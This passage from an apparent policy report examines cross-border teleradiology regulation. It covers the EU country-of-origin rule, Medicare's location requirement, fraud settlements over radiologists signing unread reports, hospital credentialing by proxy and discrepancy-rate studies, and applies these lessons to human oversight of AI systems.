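### Can a country ban the advertising instead?

If a member state cannot impose its licensing rules on a remote doctor, it may still try to stop companies from advertising the doctor's services. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this is allowed, in pending case C-265/26.

Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles Hageseth's. A company based in Germany runs a website that offers treatment for erectile dysfunction, hair loss, premature ejaculation and acne. For erectile dysfunction, the customer fills in a questionnaire about symptoms, intolerances and current medicines. A doctor in Ireland writes a prescription based on the answers, and a mail-order pharmacy sends the drug. The doctor and patient never meet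 or speak.

California charged Hageseth with a felony for work of this kind, whereas the German dispute is over the website. An association that protects fair competition on behalf of doctors, clinics and medical associations sued the company under Section 9 of Germany's Drug Advertising Act. Section 9 generally bans advertising for remote treatment, except for treatment through communication media when generally recognised professional standards do not require a personal consultation.

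The company won at first instance in Munich but lost on appeal. The appeal court held that erectile dysfunction generally calls for a personal consultation, because it can have psychological causes that need therapy. Taylor Wessing explains that, in the court's view, advertising the treatment could be illegal whether or not Irish or German professional law allowed the treatment itself.

On 26 March 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice paused the case to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law rules out such a ban when the doctors are established in another member state and the treatment falls short of the standards recognised in Germany. The German court had already concluded that the ban restricts the freedom, guaranteed by the EU treaties, to offer services across borders. The EU court has yet to decide whether the risks of remote treatment justify that restriction on public health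 grounds.

DrSmile does not settle this, partly because the advertiser and the doctors are in different countries. The E-Commerce Directive applies the rules of the provider's country to advertising as well as qualifications. Irish rules would then govern the Irish doctors' remote care, but the company that runs the website is German, so German law seems to govern its advertising.

The outcome matters more for companies that sell to the public than for radiology, because patients rarely choose who reads their scans and a reading company can approach hospitals directly. But if Germany wins, a member state will be able to enforce its own medical standards against the local business that brings in the patients, even when it has no power over the doctors, and for remote reads the equivalent business is the hospital.

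### What the EU rule depends on

Austria's Supreme Court was concerned about the country-of-origin rule because protecting patients may require remote providers to follow the rules of the patient's country. In the DrSmile case, a company that broke Austria's rule that only dentists may own a group dental practice could still treat Austrians from Germany. A provider can therefore establish itself where the rules are lenient and serve the whole EU from there.

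For doctors and dentists, other parts of EU law reduce the risk. The Professional Qualifications Directive sets minimum training for both professions in every member state, so an Austrian hospital that uses a radiologist in Munich can assume the radiologist has at least that training. Member states must also warn one another when they bar a doctor from practising, so a radiologist who loses a licence in one country should not be able to keep practising unnoticed in another.

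The patient's country gets much less help with inspection. The Court of Justice of the European Union's reasoning does not give Austrian regulators a right to visit a German clinic or examine its records, so they have to rely on the German authorities, who have less reason to act when all the injured patients live elsewhere. A hospital can partly make up for this by writing a right to audit into its contract with the reading company, but DrSmile's customers dealt with the clinic as individuals and lacked the bargaining power to demand one.

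The minimum training requirements and the warnings make the rule tolerable. Without them, one member state would have to accept another's licence without knowing what it stood for. Even with both in place, lawmakers dropped a proposed article on cross-border telemedicine from the European Health Data Space Regulation, a recent EU law on health records, after member states resisted it. The rule for remote care therefore still rests on a few lines of a 2011 directive.

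### Would the rule work for AI overseers?

AI overseers in the EU may already fall under a country-of-origin rule. The E-Commerce Directive covers services, medical or not, normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at a customer's individual request. A company in Lisbon that monitors an Austrian lender's AI system for a fee and overrides its bad decisions seems to fit that definition. If it does, the company would have to follow Portugal's rules on qualifications and authorisation, not Austria's. EU-wide laws such as the AI Act would still apply in both countries.

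If the lender employed the overseers itself and let them work from Lisbon, the country-of-origin rule would not cover them, because the E-Commerce Directive does not treat the relationship between employee and employer as an online service. The rule would still cover someone in Lisbon who did the same work for a contractor.

The larger problem is that countries have few qualifications in AI oversight to recognise. Austria recognises a German dental licence because both countries train dentists to a common minimum. AI overseers have no shared course or examination that an Austrian client could use to judge what an overseer in Lisbon can do.

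There is also no register of overseers from which a bad one could be removed. If the lender found that an overseer had been rubber-stamping decisions, it could end the contract, but it would have no professional regulator to tell. The same person could be overseeing a hospital's system in Spain a week later. If the overseer belongs to an established profession, as a radiologist does, that profession's regulator can remove them from its register, but only for misconduct it considers within its remit.

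Inspection may be easier for AI oversight than for dentistry. The work happens on a computer, so the client can record what the overseer saw, how long they spent on it and what they changed, and examine those records without sending anyone to Lisbon. If the overseer steps in only when something looks wrong, the records would also need to include the cases where they did nothing.

A country-of-origin rule makes sense for AI overseers only once there is a shared minimum standard and a way to report people who fall below it. If the EU applies the rule before then, overseers will answer to whichever country they work from, which may have no standard for them.

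## What do final-read rules require, and do they work?

The United States controls where remote radiologists work mainly through payment. Medicare does not pay for services performed outside the country, so a practice that wants to bill it for a final read needs a radiologist in the United States to do that read. A radiologist abroad can still do the preliminary read. The rule is fairly good at ensuring that American authorities can find whoever signs a report, but much worse at ensuring that the signer has looked at the scan.

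### What Medicare pays for

The legal basis is section 1862(a)(4) of the Social Security Act, which prohibits payment for items and services furnished outside the United States. Section 411.9 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets out the same basic rule. The main exceptions are for patients treated in a foreign hospital, such as when the nearest suitable hospital in an emergency is across the border, and do not cover scans taken in the United States and read abroad.

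The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, addressed overseas radiology in a manual revision, *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007). Medicare will not pay for a medical service "(or a portion of it)" that an American provider subcontracts to someone abroad. The manual's example is a radiologist in India who analyses scans taken in the United States. Medicare would pay neither that radiologist nor the American facility for the work done in India, so the facility can't avoid the rule by sending the bill itself. CMS presented the revision as a clarification, and Diagnostic Imaging confirmed that Medicare had long refused to pay for final reads done abroad.

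The manual passage doesn't use the words "preliminary" or "final", but the distinction matters because practices bill only for the final read. For NightHawk's clients, the overnight read was an overhead expense.

The phrase "a portion of it" makes it less clear how the rule applies when someone abroad writes a draft and an American radiologist corrects it. A strict reading would bar payment for at least part of the result. In the main enforcement case, described below, the government's position implied a more lenient reading, under which the practice could bill if the American radiologist reviewed all the images and made any necessary changes to the draft.

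The rule can exclude even a practice's most senior doctor if he is abroad. AAPC's *Practice Management Alert*, a newsletter on medical billing, answered a question from a New York practice whose Medicare patient had complained that none of its doctors was "old enough" to interpret her scan. She wanted the most senior radiologist, who was in Europe, so the practice sent him the scan and he sent back a report. The newsletter replied that the practice could not bill for it. The practice could presumably have billed for the same interpretation if he had waited until he got home.

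Medicare also draws the boundary in some odd places. It counts Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands as part of the United States, but not a hospital that the US government owns on foreign soil. Guam and Sydney share the same time for about half the year. Yet Medicare would pay for final reads that a radiologist with the right licences did in Guam by day, while it is night in Ohio, but not for the same reads done in Sydney.

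NightHawk responded to the rule by buying American companies. Diagnostic Imaging reported that NightHawk paid $53 million for the Radlinx Group, then the third-largest US teleradiology company, whose doctors all worked in the United States. A NightHawk executive said the purchase should ease the industry's concerns about Medicare reads done abroad.

The location requirement does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed a large set of anti-fraud rules, which are open for comment until 19 January 2027. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rules would give the agency more power to screen providers and to refuse or revoke their enrolment. *CMS Proposes 30-Day Medicare Reporting Rule for Diagnostic Facilities* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a provision closer to radiology, which would require independent diagnostic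 testing facilities to report changes to their enrolment details within 30 days. The article mentions no change for reads done abroad.

### The Radiology Group

The Radiology Group, a teleradiology company in Atlanta, had American radiologists sign reports drafted by contractors in India. In March 2024 the company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, agreed to pay $3.1 million to settle a civil fraud case over its bills from April 2013 to July 2019. About $2.7 million goes to the federal government and the rest to states. The *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) includes several pages of facts that the company and Lalaji admitted, so it is the best available account of how a final-read system can fail.

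Hospitals, urgent care centres and doctors' offices across the country sent the company their scans. The contractors in India, who had no American licence and could not bill federal health programmes, examined the images first and drafted a report. One of the company's American radiologists then had to examine the images independently, review the draft, make any necessary changes and sign it. The company and Lalaji admitted knowing that they could not bill federal programmes unless the radiologist did all this.

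One radiologist, whom the court papers call Radiologist A, signed more than 100,000 reports during the period. Radiologist A repeatedly approved drafts from India without looking at the relevant images or meaningfully reviewing the text, and often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds. In December 2017, Radiologist A approved a report on a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds.

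A CT scan can contain from 50 to more than 1,000 images. The court papers don't give the number for that scan, but the radiologist would have needed to view about three images a second if it had 50, about 31 if it had 500, and more than 62 if it had 1,000. Even at three a second, there would have been no time left to read the draft. The company and Lalaji accepted that nobody could have reviewed all the images and properly considered changes in that time. The radiologists whom Huang and colleagues studied spent ten times as long, on average, on an AI-drafted X-ray report, although an X-ray examination usually has only a few images.

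In 2017 the company began to track how long its radiologists spent on images and reports, and in its own review it described Radiologist A's times as "notably short", especially for MRI and CT. In October 2017, two months before the 16-second approval, it advised Radiologist A to aim for more realistic times.

Hospitals probably could not have seen this from the speeds that the company advertised. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found average turnaround times on the company's website that ranged from about 8 minutes for a hospital stroke patient to about 24 minutes for an emergency CT scan. A radiologist who signed drafts without checking the scans would shorten these times. If the times cover the whole process, including the draft, they also don't show how long the signer spent on the scan.

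The company's reporting platform let the American radiologist tag a finding as critical so that the treating doctor would see it quickly. The contractors in India could not apply this tag, and hospitals repeatedly complained that Radiologist A had left it off when it was needed. Without it, the treating doctor might not have known to read a report at once, even if the draft described an emergency correctly.

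The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Lalaji and the company blamed a rogue employee who would not follow directions and whom they eventually fired. This is a weak defence, because the company let Radiologist A keep signing after its own records had revealed the problem. The Department of Justice also alleged that more than one radiologist was involved, referring in *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company* to "certain radiologists" who rubber-stamped drafts.

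Two whistleblowers, Allison Lynes and Jeffrey Zuckerman, brought the case in April 2019 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep a share of what it recovers. The government formally joined the suit in March 2024, when it settled the case. By then the earliest bills were almost 11 years old.

The sum does not measure the harm to patients. Half of the federal payment is restitution for the government. The government relied on the company's sworn financial disclosures when it agreed to the settlement, and is letting the company pay in instalments until June 2027, so the amount may partly reflect what the company could afford. The settlement does not direct any of the money to patients, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution could find no count of those affected. We therefore know that reviews were missing, but not how many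 reports were wrong.

### Good readers in the wrong place

The same settlement covered a radiologist who worked for The Radiology Group from home in the United Kingdom. The company billed Medicare for this radiologist's reads under Lalaji's name. It admitted knowing that the radiologist worked abroad and that Medicare did not pay for such work, although Lalaji told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a billing company had given The Radiology Group bad advice.

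Using the wrong name was dishonest, whatever one thinks of the location requirement. But Medicare would still have refused to pay if the company had used the right one. The court papers do not suggest that the radiologist in Britain misread anything. That radiologist had read the scans for these bills, while Radiologist A met the location requirement without looking at them.

Mori, Bean and Brooks, a radiology practice in Jacksonville, Florida, paid $1.4 million in a similar case in 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *Jacksonville Radiology Practice Agrees To Pay $1.4 Million*, the government alleged that the practice had billed federal programmes for scans that radiologists interpreted abroad between April 2012 and February 2019. The announcement does not mention any misread scan or unqualified reader. Thomas Heyck, a radiologist who used to work there, brought the suit as a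 whistleblower and received 19 per cent of the settlement, about $266,000.

A second allegation is that the practice billed for some scans as if a radiologist in the United States had done the original read, when that radiologist had done a second read after a first one abroad. This is harder to interpret, because NightHawk's clients also billed for second reads after a first one abroad, apparently without trouble. The difference may be that the local radiologists in NightHawk's system interpreted the scans afresh, while the Jacksonville practice allegedly misdescribed what its second reader had done. The announcement gives too little detail to settle this.

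The law firm Reed Smith, commenting on the Radiology Group case, told radiologists that whoever gives the official interpretation must read the images independently and prepare their own report. This is stricter than the condition The Radiology Group admitted breaking, which allowed an American radiologist to correct and sign someone else's draft. The American College of Radiology partly shares the law firm's view. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that foreign contractors can be appropriate in some circumstances, but that the same person must interpret the scan and submit the report.

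Medicare's location requirement also affects people who monitor patients continuously. BioTelemetry and its subsidiary CardioNet agreed to pay $44.9 million over heart monitoring done by technicians abroad, according to the Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies to Pay More than $44.8 Million*. That is about 14 times what The Radiology Group paid over rubber-stamping, though the two businesses were probably very different in size.

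### Seventy thousand signatures in Georgia

A radiologist can sign unread reports without sending any work abroad. Rajashakher Reddy ran a company in Atlanta that read scans remotely for hospitals in the American Southeast, most of which had no full-time radiologist. According to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months in 2007 and early 2008. Computer records showed that he had opened the images fewer than 5,900 times. Even if each time was for a different patient, he looked at images for at most about 8 per cent of the reports.

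Technicians who were not doctors had examined most of the scans and written the reports. Reddy could employ them for a fraction of the cost of a radiologist. He sometimes signed their reports himself and sometimes told employees to sign with his password. Prosecutors produced dozens of reports signed in his name while he was on a plane without internet access.

In July 2011 a jury convicted Reddy of 30 counts. Radiology Business' *Teleradiology Provider Convicted of Fraud* lists 20 of wire fraud, five of mail fraud, four of healthcare fraud and one of obstructing justice. It also reports that the jury acquitted him of five other wire fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution.

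The location requirement would not have stopped Reddy, because he was an American radiologist with an American company and his technicians were not a foreign workforce. Prosecutors treated signing a report without reading the scan as a fraud on the hospitals and insurers, who had paid for a doctor's opinion and not received one. They didn't need to prove that any particular report was wrong.

### What review times can prove

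Review times can reveal when a review was too short to be adequate, but they can't confirm that a longer one was careful. Nobody can properly review a large CT scan in sixteen seconds, but someone who has the scan open for ten minutes may be reviewing it carefully or talking on the phone.

Counting reports is a cruder check. Reddy's 70,000 reports in eight months amount to nearly 300 a day with no days off, which should have alarmed anyone who saw the total. If Radiologist A worked throughout the period the settlement covers, 100,000 reports is only about 60 per working day, which might not have stood out, especially if many were simple X-rays. The Radiology Group found the problem because it recorded the time spent on each case and could separate CT and MRI from the rest.

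A minimum reading time would have to vary with the type of scan and the number of images. It would also be easy to satisfy, since a radiologist who knows that the system flags anything under a minute can wait a minute. A check on which images the radiologist opened is harder to get around, and records of this kind provided the most damaging evidence against Reddy. But a determined radiologist could still scroll through the images without paying attention.

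It also matters who keeps the records. When the government demanded Reddy's access logs, he told employees to destroy them and produce false ones showing that he had viewed the images, which was the basis of the obstruction charge. A hospital that wants reliable evidence should therefore keep its own copy of the logs or get one directly from the company that runs the software. The Radiology Group's records seem to have been accurate, but the company kept them internally and did too little about them. A hospital with the same figures in October 2017 could have stopped accepting reports from Radiologist A.

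### Is the location requirement worth its cost?

Defenders of the final-read rule can cite Reddy's case. He was a named person in Georgia, so investigators could demand his records, question his staff and put him on trial. Van Moore and colleagues warned that American courts may be unable to reach a reader abroad, even one with an American licence.

This argument is stronger for prosecuting crimes than for recovering money. The government recovered money from American companies in the Radiology Group and Mori, Bean and Brooks cases, and did not need to pursue anyone abroad. Medicare could get much of the same protection by requiring an American company to accept responsibility for every foreign read and to keep records that investigators can inspect. The government would find it harder to imprison a foreign reader, but that matters mostly in extreme cases like Reddy's.

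Critics say the rule protects American radiologists' pay, and it does, because a practice cannot replace its final readers with cheaper ones in India. Diagnostic Imaging described the 2007 manual revision as a response to American radiologists' worries about foreign competition. But the underlying law covers medical care in general, so Congress probably didn't write it with radiologists in mind.

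The American College of Radiology (ACR) supports a bill that would let foreign doctors stay after training in the United States if they work in areas with too few physicians, according to Radiology Business' *Lawmakers propose radiologist-supported bill to relieve shortages via foreign-born physicians*. The ACR also supports exempting healthcare employers from a $100,000 fee on certain new work visas. This is only weak evidence against simple protectionism, because a doctor who moves to North Carolina will expect an American salary, while one who reads the same scans from Bengaluru may not.

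The shortage of radiologists makes the restriction more burdensome. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that the time between scan and interpretation rose by 27 per cent from 2023 to 2024 in a study of 2.9 million outpatient scans of Medicare patients. Another study, cited in Radiology Business' *Lawmakers propose radiology-supported bill to address physician shortages*, estimated that the shortage would last into 2055 without intervention. Both studies came from the American College of Radiology's research institute, which has an interest in showing that the country needs more radiologists.

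Dropping the location requirement would probably help less than these figures suggest. Radiologists abroad would still need a state licence and hospital privileges, and few are likely to have them. The change would mainly help Americans who want to live abroad and practices that need final reads at night. Before large numbers of Indian radiologists could do final reads, states would also have to change their licensing rules.

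A bill before Congress would have Medicare pay for services that radiologist assistants perform under a radiologist's supervision (Imaging Technology News, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Medicare Access to Radiology Care Act*, 2026). The assistants would be in the United States, so the location requirement would not be an obstacle. Reddy's case raises the question of how anyone would verify the supervision.

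The objection that a radiologist can sign a report without examining the images seems more serious than the one about pay. The location requirement relies on the American signer to protect patients, but Radiologist A's signature added almost nothing to the drafts from India except the right to bill for them. The patient would have been better off with a careful radiologist in Britain, whom Medicare would not pay. Requiring proof that the signer examined the images would protect patients more than restricting where the signer works. Medicare could have both rules, but it has much better reasons to require proof. Such proof would not show that the signer read the images well, which hospitals test separately by comparing readers' disagreements.

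### When the draft comes from an AI

An American radiologist in Ohio who signs a draft written by AI meets the location requirement, just as if the draft had come from India. The requirement for a real review should apply too. The Radiology Group faced a legal case because it billed for a radiologist's interpretation when no qualified radiologist had made one, and such a bill would be just as false if software had written the draft. However, the case ended in a settlement, so no judge has ruled on how much review is enough, and the admitted facts concern drafts written by people.

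If Reed Smith's standard is correct, radiologists must independently prepare their own reports and could not sign an AI draft even after checking every image and correcting every error. That would make AI drafting nearly useless for billed work in the United States. The condition in the Radiology Group settlement is more sensible because it depends on whether the radiologist looked at the images and thought about them, rather than on who wrote the first draft.

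Even that condition could be hard to meet when AI is used. The company and Lalaji admitted that the American radiologist had to review "all of the images", though elsewhere the court papers refer only to the relevant ones. Some software could save time by picking out the images that seem to show an abnormality. A radiologist who looked only at those would be relying on the software not to have missed anything in the others, and might not have done the review that Medicare is paying for.

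It is also unclear how the location requirement applies to AI services supplied from abroad. Medicare has paid for some imaging AI since 2018, although it has denied about 53 per cent of radiologists' claims for it, according to Radiology Business (2025). The 2007 manual bars payment for any part of a service subcontracted to a "provider or supplier" outside the country. If an American hospital buys image analysis from a company in Dublin whose software runs on a server in Virginia, the manual's example of a doctor in India gives little guidance on whether the analysis took place in Ireland or the United States.

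Rubber-stamping may be harder to detect when the drafts are good. If software makes a serious mistake in one report in a hundred, a signer who never checks the images will still sign 99 acceptable reports for every bad one, and hospitals may have little to complain about. People also tend to accept a machine's output too readily, so a careful signer may become less careful over time. Records of time spent and images opened would reveal the lack of review before a patient came to harm.

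Only the American radiologist could apply the critical tag, so its absence gave hospitals a sign that the radiologist was not doing the job. An AI system could include a similar check by leaving one judgement to the human, such as how urgent a finding is, and hiding its own answer until the human has given theirs. But this design can be dangerous, because a contractor in India who spotted an emergency had no way to mark it as one. The software should still be able to raise an alarm if the human doesn't.

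These checks work only for what Baum and Laux call a gate, an overseer who has to approve each output. A switch is an overseer who steps in only when necessary, so there is usually no review time to measure. A government could still require a switch to work from a particular country, as Medicare in effect does for the technicians who monitor heart patients. It would then know where to find the overseer after an accident, but would need other evidence that the person had been watching.

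## How do hospitals check that remote readers are competent?

Hospitals examine a remote reader's record before the work starts, then compare some of their reads with another radiologist's. American rules let a hospital rely on the reader's employer for most of the initial vetting. Comparing reads gives better evidence of skill than vetting does, but a typical audit re-examines so few scans that it may take years to tell a mediocre reader from a good one.

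### Vetting before the first scan

When a doctor applies to work at an American hospital, the medical staff examine the doctor's credentials and make a recommendation to the governing body, which decides. The staff normally confirm the doctor's licence, specialist training and previous posts. The hospital must also search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when the doctor applies and every two years after that. The search is less useful for someone who has practised mostly abroad, because foreign courts and regulators don't generally report to the data bank.

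American hospitals expect offshore readers to have certification from the American Board of Radiology, a licence in every relevant state, and privileges and malpractice insurance at each hospital, according to Kalyanpur and Mathur (2023) in *Offshore reporting of radiologic examinations supplementing healthcare delivery worthy of Medicare reimbursement*. Kalyanpur works for a reading company in Bengaluru and wants Medicare to pay for its final reads, so he has an interest in presenting the vetting as strict. But these requirements closely follow what Van Moore and colleagues recommended for the American College of Radiology. Under eCFR's *42 CFR 482.12*, the federal rule on hospitals' governing bodies, privileges may not depend solely on certification or on membership of a specialist society.

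A hospital can also limit a radiologist's privileges to adults' scans. In *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?*, paediatric radiologists re-examined 464 children's scans that other doctors had read on call, and judged that 20.2 per cent had been misdiagnosed. General radiologists made more of these mistakes than residents, who are still in training. The reviewers may have been inclined to find that hospitals need more paediatric radiologists. Even so, a hospital would struggle to defend letting general radiologists read children's scans just because they are fully qualified.

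Some reading companies test radiologists' skill directly. Hetenyi, Goelz and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Assurance of a Cross-Border and Sub-Specialized Teleradiology Service*, describe the methods of Telemedicine Clinic, where most of them work or have worked. The company reads scans for hospitals in Britain, Sweden and Denmark, mainly from Barcelona by day and from Australia during the European night. Applicants need at least two years' experience in their specialty after their board examination, and the head of the relevant section, such as neuroradiology, gives them test cases. For a new radiologist's first two to six months, a second radiologist checks every report.

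### Letting the employer do the vetting

In credentialing by proxy, a hospital relies on another institution's vetting of a remote practitioner instead of repeating it. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs* (2011) introduced the current American rules for this, which took effect that July. Until then, hospitals had to vet remote doctors as if they worked on site. A small hospital that wanted help from a large teaching hospital might have to vet hundreds of specialists.

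Many hospitals already relied on vetting by another accredited institution. *Cyber Doctors* (Burtner, 2009) explains that the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, allowed this. The practice did not meet CMS's requirements, but CMS did not routinely check most accredited hospitals for compliance. In July 2010 the Commission's accreditation programme lost its special legal status, and the Commission had to bring its standards into line with CMS's. CMS decided that full vetting at every hospital was wasteful and changed its own rules instead.

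Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019), a hospital can rely on a reading company's vetting if it has a written agreement with the company and the following conditions hold:

1. The company's vetting at least meets the federal standards for a hospital's own vetting.
2. The company has granted the reader privileges and gives the hospital a current list of them.
3. The reader holds a licence that the hospital's state has issued or recognises.
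4. The hospital reviews the reader's performance and sends the results to the company, for use in its periodic appraisals. At a minimum, it must send all adverse events that result from the reader's work and all complaints about the reader.

Similar conditions apply if the supplier is a hospital that takes part in Medicare, but CMS then relies on inspections or approved accreditation for assurance of the supplier's vetting. A parallel rule in the eCFR covers critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and rural.

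The hospital's governing body still grants the privileges and can insist on doing its own vetting. CMS also expects the hospital to have access to a reader's complete file on request. CMS estimated that a hospital would spend 24 hours and about $2,000 drawing up an agreement. NightHawk, with its large licensing staff, could have saved a lot of work under such a system.

In this arrangement, the performance data are the main evidence of how well someone reads, but the rules require hospitals to report little. CMS first proposed that hospitals report adverse events that "could have resulted" from a remote doctor's work as well as those that did. The final rule requires only those that did. If a remote reader misses bleeding in the brain at 3 a.m. and a local radiologist corrects the reading at 8 a.m., before the patient gets worse, the hospital doesn't have to report the miss as an adverse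 event, though its internal review might pick it up.

CMS wanted the rule to help small hospitals that lack the expertise to vet specialists, but those hospitals must still review the specialists' performance. A hospital with no neuroradiologist can pass on complaints about a neuroradiologist's reports, but it may not recognise a subtle mistake in one.

Two commenters opposed vetting by proxy altogether. One feared that hospital managers would use it to bypass their own medical staff and to threaten local doctors with replacement. CMS replied that the practice had been common for years and that it knew of no evidence of such problems. That lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because CMS had rarely inspected hospitals for the practice.

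### When the employer is abroad

The conditions don't require the company to be in the United States. CMS defines a "telemedicine entity" as a supplier of remote clinical services that is not a Medicare hospital and whose contracted services allow its client to meet Medicare's standards. A reading company in Bengaluru seems to fit, as does an Indian hospital, because the definition includes hospitals outside Medicare.

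CMS acknowledged that it has no direct authority over teleradiology suppliers, and it doesn't approve the schemes that accredit them. Its rules therefore apply to the American hospital instead. Inspectors can ask the hospital for the written agreement, but they have no power to visit a supplier's office in Bengaluru and check whether anyone confirmed a reader's training.

The radiologist in Bengaluru from the earlier example reads for hospitals in California, Ohio and Michigan. All three could rely on her employer's vetting, though she would still need the same licences and privileges. Her employer would check her record once instead of each hospital checking it separately, but if the employer missed something, all three hospitals might miss it too.

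### Checking finished reads

RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scheme, builds checks into radiologists' ordinary work. Radiologists interpreting a new scan often have an older one from the same patient for comparison, and they score how far they agree with the older scan's original interpretation. According to *Quality care and safety know no borders* (2007), the College collects the scores and lets radiologists compare themselves confidentially with their peers.

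The scheme originally used a scale from 1 to 4. Scores in the current version have a number, which indicates whether the radiologist should have caught the finding, and a letter, which indicates whether the disagreement is likely to matter clinically. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* applied these scores to 1,250 CT reports, comparing trainees' provisional versions with consultants' final ones.

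| Score | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement | 1,075 |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically | 76 |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter clinically | 34 |
| 3a | Should have been caught, unlikely to matter clinically | 24 |
| 3b | Should have been caught, likely to matter clinically | 41 |

Adding the two "b" scores gives a serious discrepancy rate of 6 per cent.

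RADPEER's usual method doesn't suit overnight emergency work very well. It leaves out a patient who has one head scan after a car crash and never needs another, and it may leave out a patient who has the next scan at a different hospital.

Double reading avoids this problem by giving a second radiologist a sample of new cases. Telemedicine Clinic's software randomly assigns at least 5 per cent of planned scans for a second read before the report goes out. Hetenyi and colleagues note that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists treats a 5 per cent review rate as a sign of good practice. If the second radiologist makes a clinically relevant change, the report goes back to the first. If the two can't agree, a third radiologist, usually the head of the section, decides. The hospital receives only the agreed version.

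The company checks emergency reads least, even though a mistake in one can do harm within hours. In 2021 it reviewed 2.6 per cent of them, and only after the treating doctor had received the report. This is understandable, because a second read takes time and emergency patients can't always wait.

Comparing preliminary reads with final reads is the most thorough of these methods. A local radiologist has to examine every overnight scan anyway, so the hospital can compare all of the remote reader's reports with the final ones. The only extra work is recording the disagreements and grading them consistently, though that takes discipline on a busy morning.

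### What the comparisons have found

Recent studies don't suggest that reading from a distance makes radiologists less accurate. In the best comparison, *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), twenty radiologists at a German university hospital read after-hours CT scans from their own hospital and from eight smaller ones. A senior radiologist reviewed every report on the next working day. The same radiologists read both sets of scans, so differences in their ability can't explain the result. They were at a slight disadvantage on the remote scans because they couldn't see those patients' earlier scans.

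Serious discrepancies were about equally common in remote and in-house reports. But the study excluded reports that someone had edited before the next weekday, and such edits were more common for in-house scans (3.9 per cent, against 1.2 per cent for remote ones). If many of those edits were corrections, the original in-house reports were somewhat worse than this comparison suggests.

This is fairly good evidence about distance but weak evidence about offshore companies. German law requires these radiologists to be close enough to reach the hospital in roughly an hour, and they worked for a university hospital. A company on another continent might hire better or worse radiologists.

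In *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT*, Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues (2024) compared a commercial service with in-house radiologists at Ealing Hospital in London. They checked CT reports against what surgeons found in surgery, which is a better standard than a second opinion. The abstract gives discrepancy rates of 5.6 per cent for the company and 9.9 per cent for the hospital, but it divides each group's mistakes by all 71 cases. Dividing by each group's own cases gives 10 per cent for the company and 23 per cent for the hospital. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The study also included only patients who had surgery, so it would have missed a dangerous scan wrongly reported as normal if the patient went home as a result.

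Overnight reading produces many disagreements even when the readers are on site. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, examined three weeks of night work by trainees in Nottingham. Of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed a patient's treatment, 45 were findings the trainee had not mentioned and 11 were findings the trainee had seen but misinterpreted. Two years later, the patients' records documented no harm from any of the discrepancies, perhaps because consultants had corrected the reports the next morning.

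| Study and readers | Reads compared | Serious discrepancies | Minor discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storjohann and colleagues: remote | 1,700 | 5.8% | 10.8% for both groups together |
| Storjohann and colleagues: in-house | 5,509 | 6.1% | 10.8% for both groups together |
| Redman and colleagues: commercial service | 40 | 10% | Not counted |
| Redman and colleagues: in-house | 31 | 23% | Not counted |
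| Dean and colleagues: trainees on site | 993 | 5.6% (1.8% major, 3.8% significant) | 8.9% |

Telemedicine Clinic's own disagreement rate for planned scans in 2021 was 4 per cent, counting only disagreements that were at least possibly relevant to the patient's care. Storjohann and colleagues cite two older studies, now mainly of historical interest. In the 2010 study, 6 per cent of remote reads needed major changes, and in the 2003 study, which covered emergency head scans, 2 per cent did.

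The type of scan affects these rates a good deal. In Nottingham, consultants disagreed with 21.6 per cent of reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis but only 5.4 per cent of those on blood vessels. A remote reader who gets mostly abdominal scans could look much worse than an equally good colleague who gets mostly vascular ones, so a fair audit should compare readers on similar types of scan.

### Why a disagreement is not the same as an error

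When two radiologists disagree, the second may be wrong. Storjohann and colleagues had to treat the senior radiologist's version as correct because data protection rules prevented them from finding out what happened to the patients. Two radiologists can also agree and both be wrong. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* notes that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 per cent of subtle but clinically important errors when they check reports.

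Many corrections also have little to do with competence. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Reviewers corrected 4 per cent of one radiologist's night reports and 61 per cent of another's daytime reports. At night, they corrected radiologists with more than ten years' experience over twice as often as those with three years. Experience seems unlikely to make radiologists that much worse. The more experienced ones may have had harder cases, or the reviewers may have been changing the style of their reports.

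Hindsight also makes missed findings hard to judge, because a tumour can be obvious on last year's scan once this year's scan shows where to look. *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* searched 135,251 reports for phrases such as "looking back" to find cases like this. The method is good at finding missed abnormalities, but it doesn't show whether a competent radiologist would have noticed them at the time.

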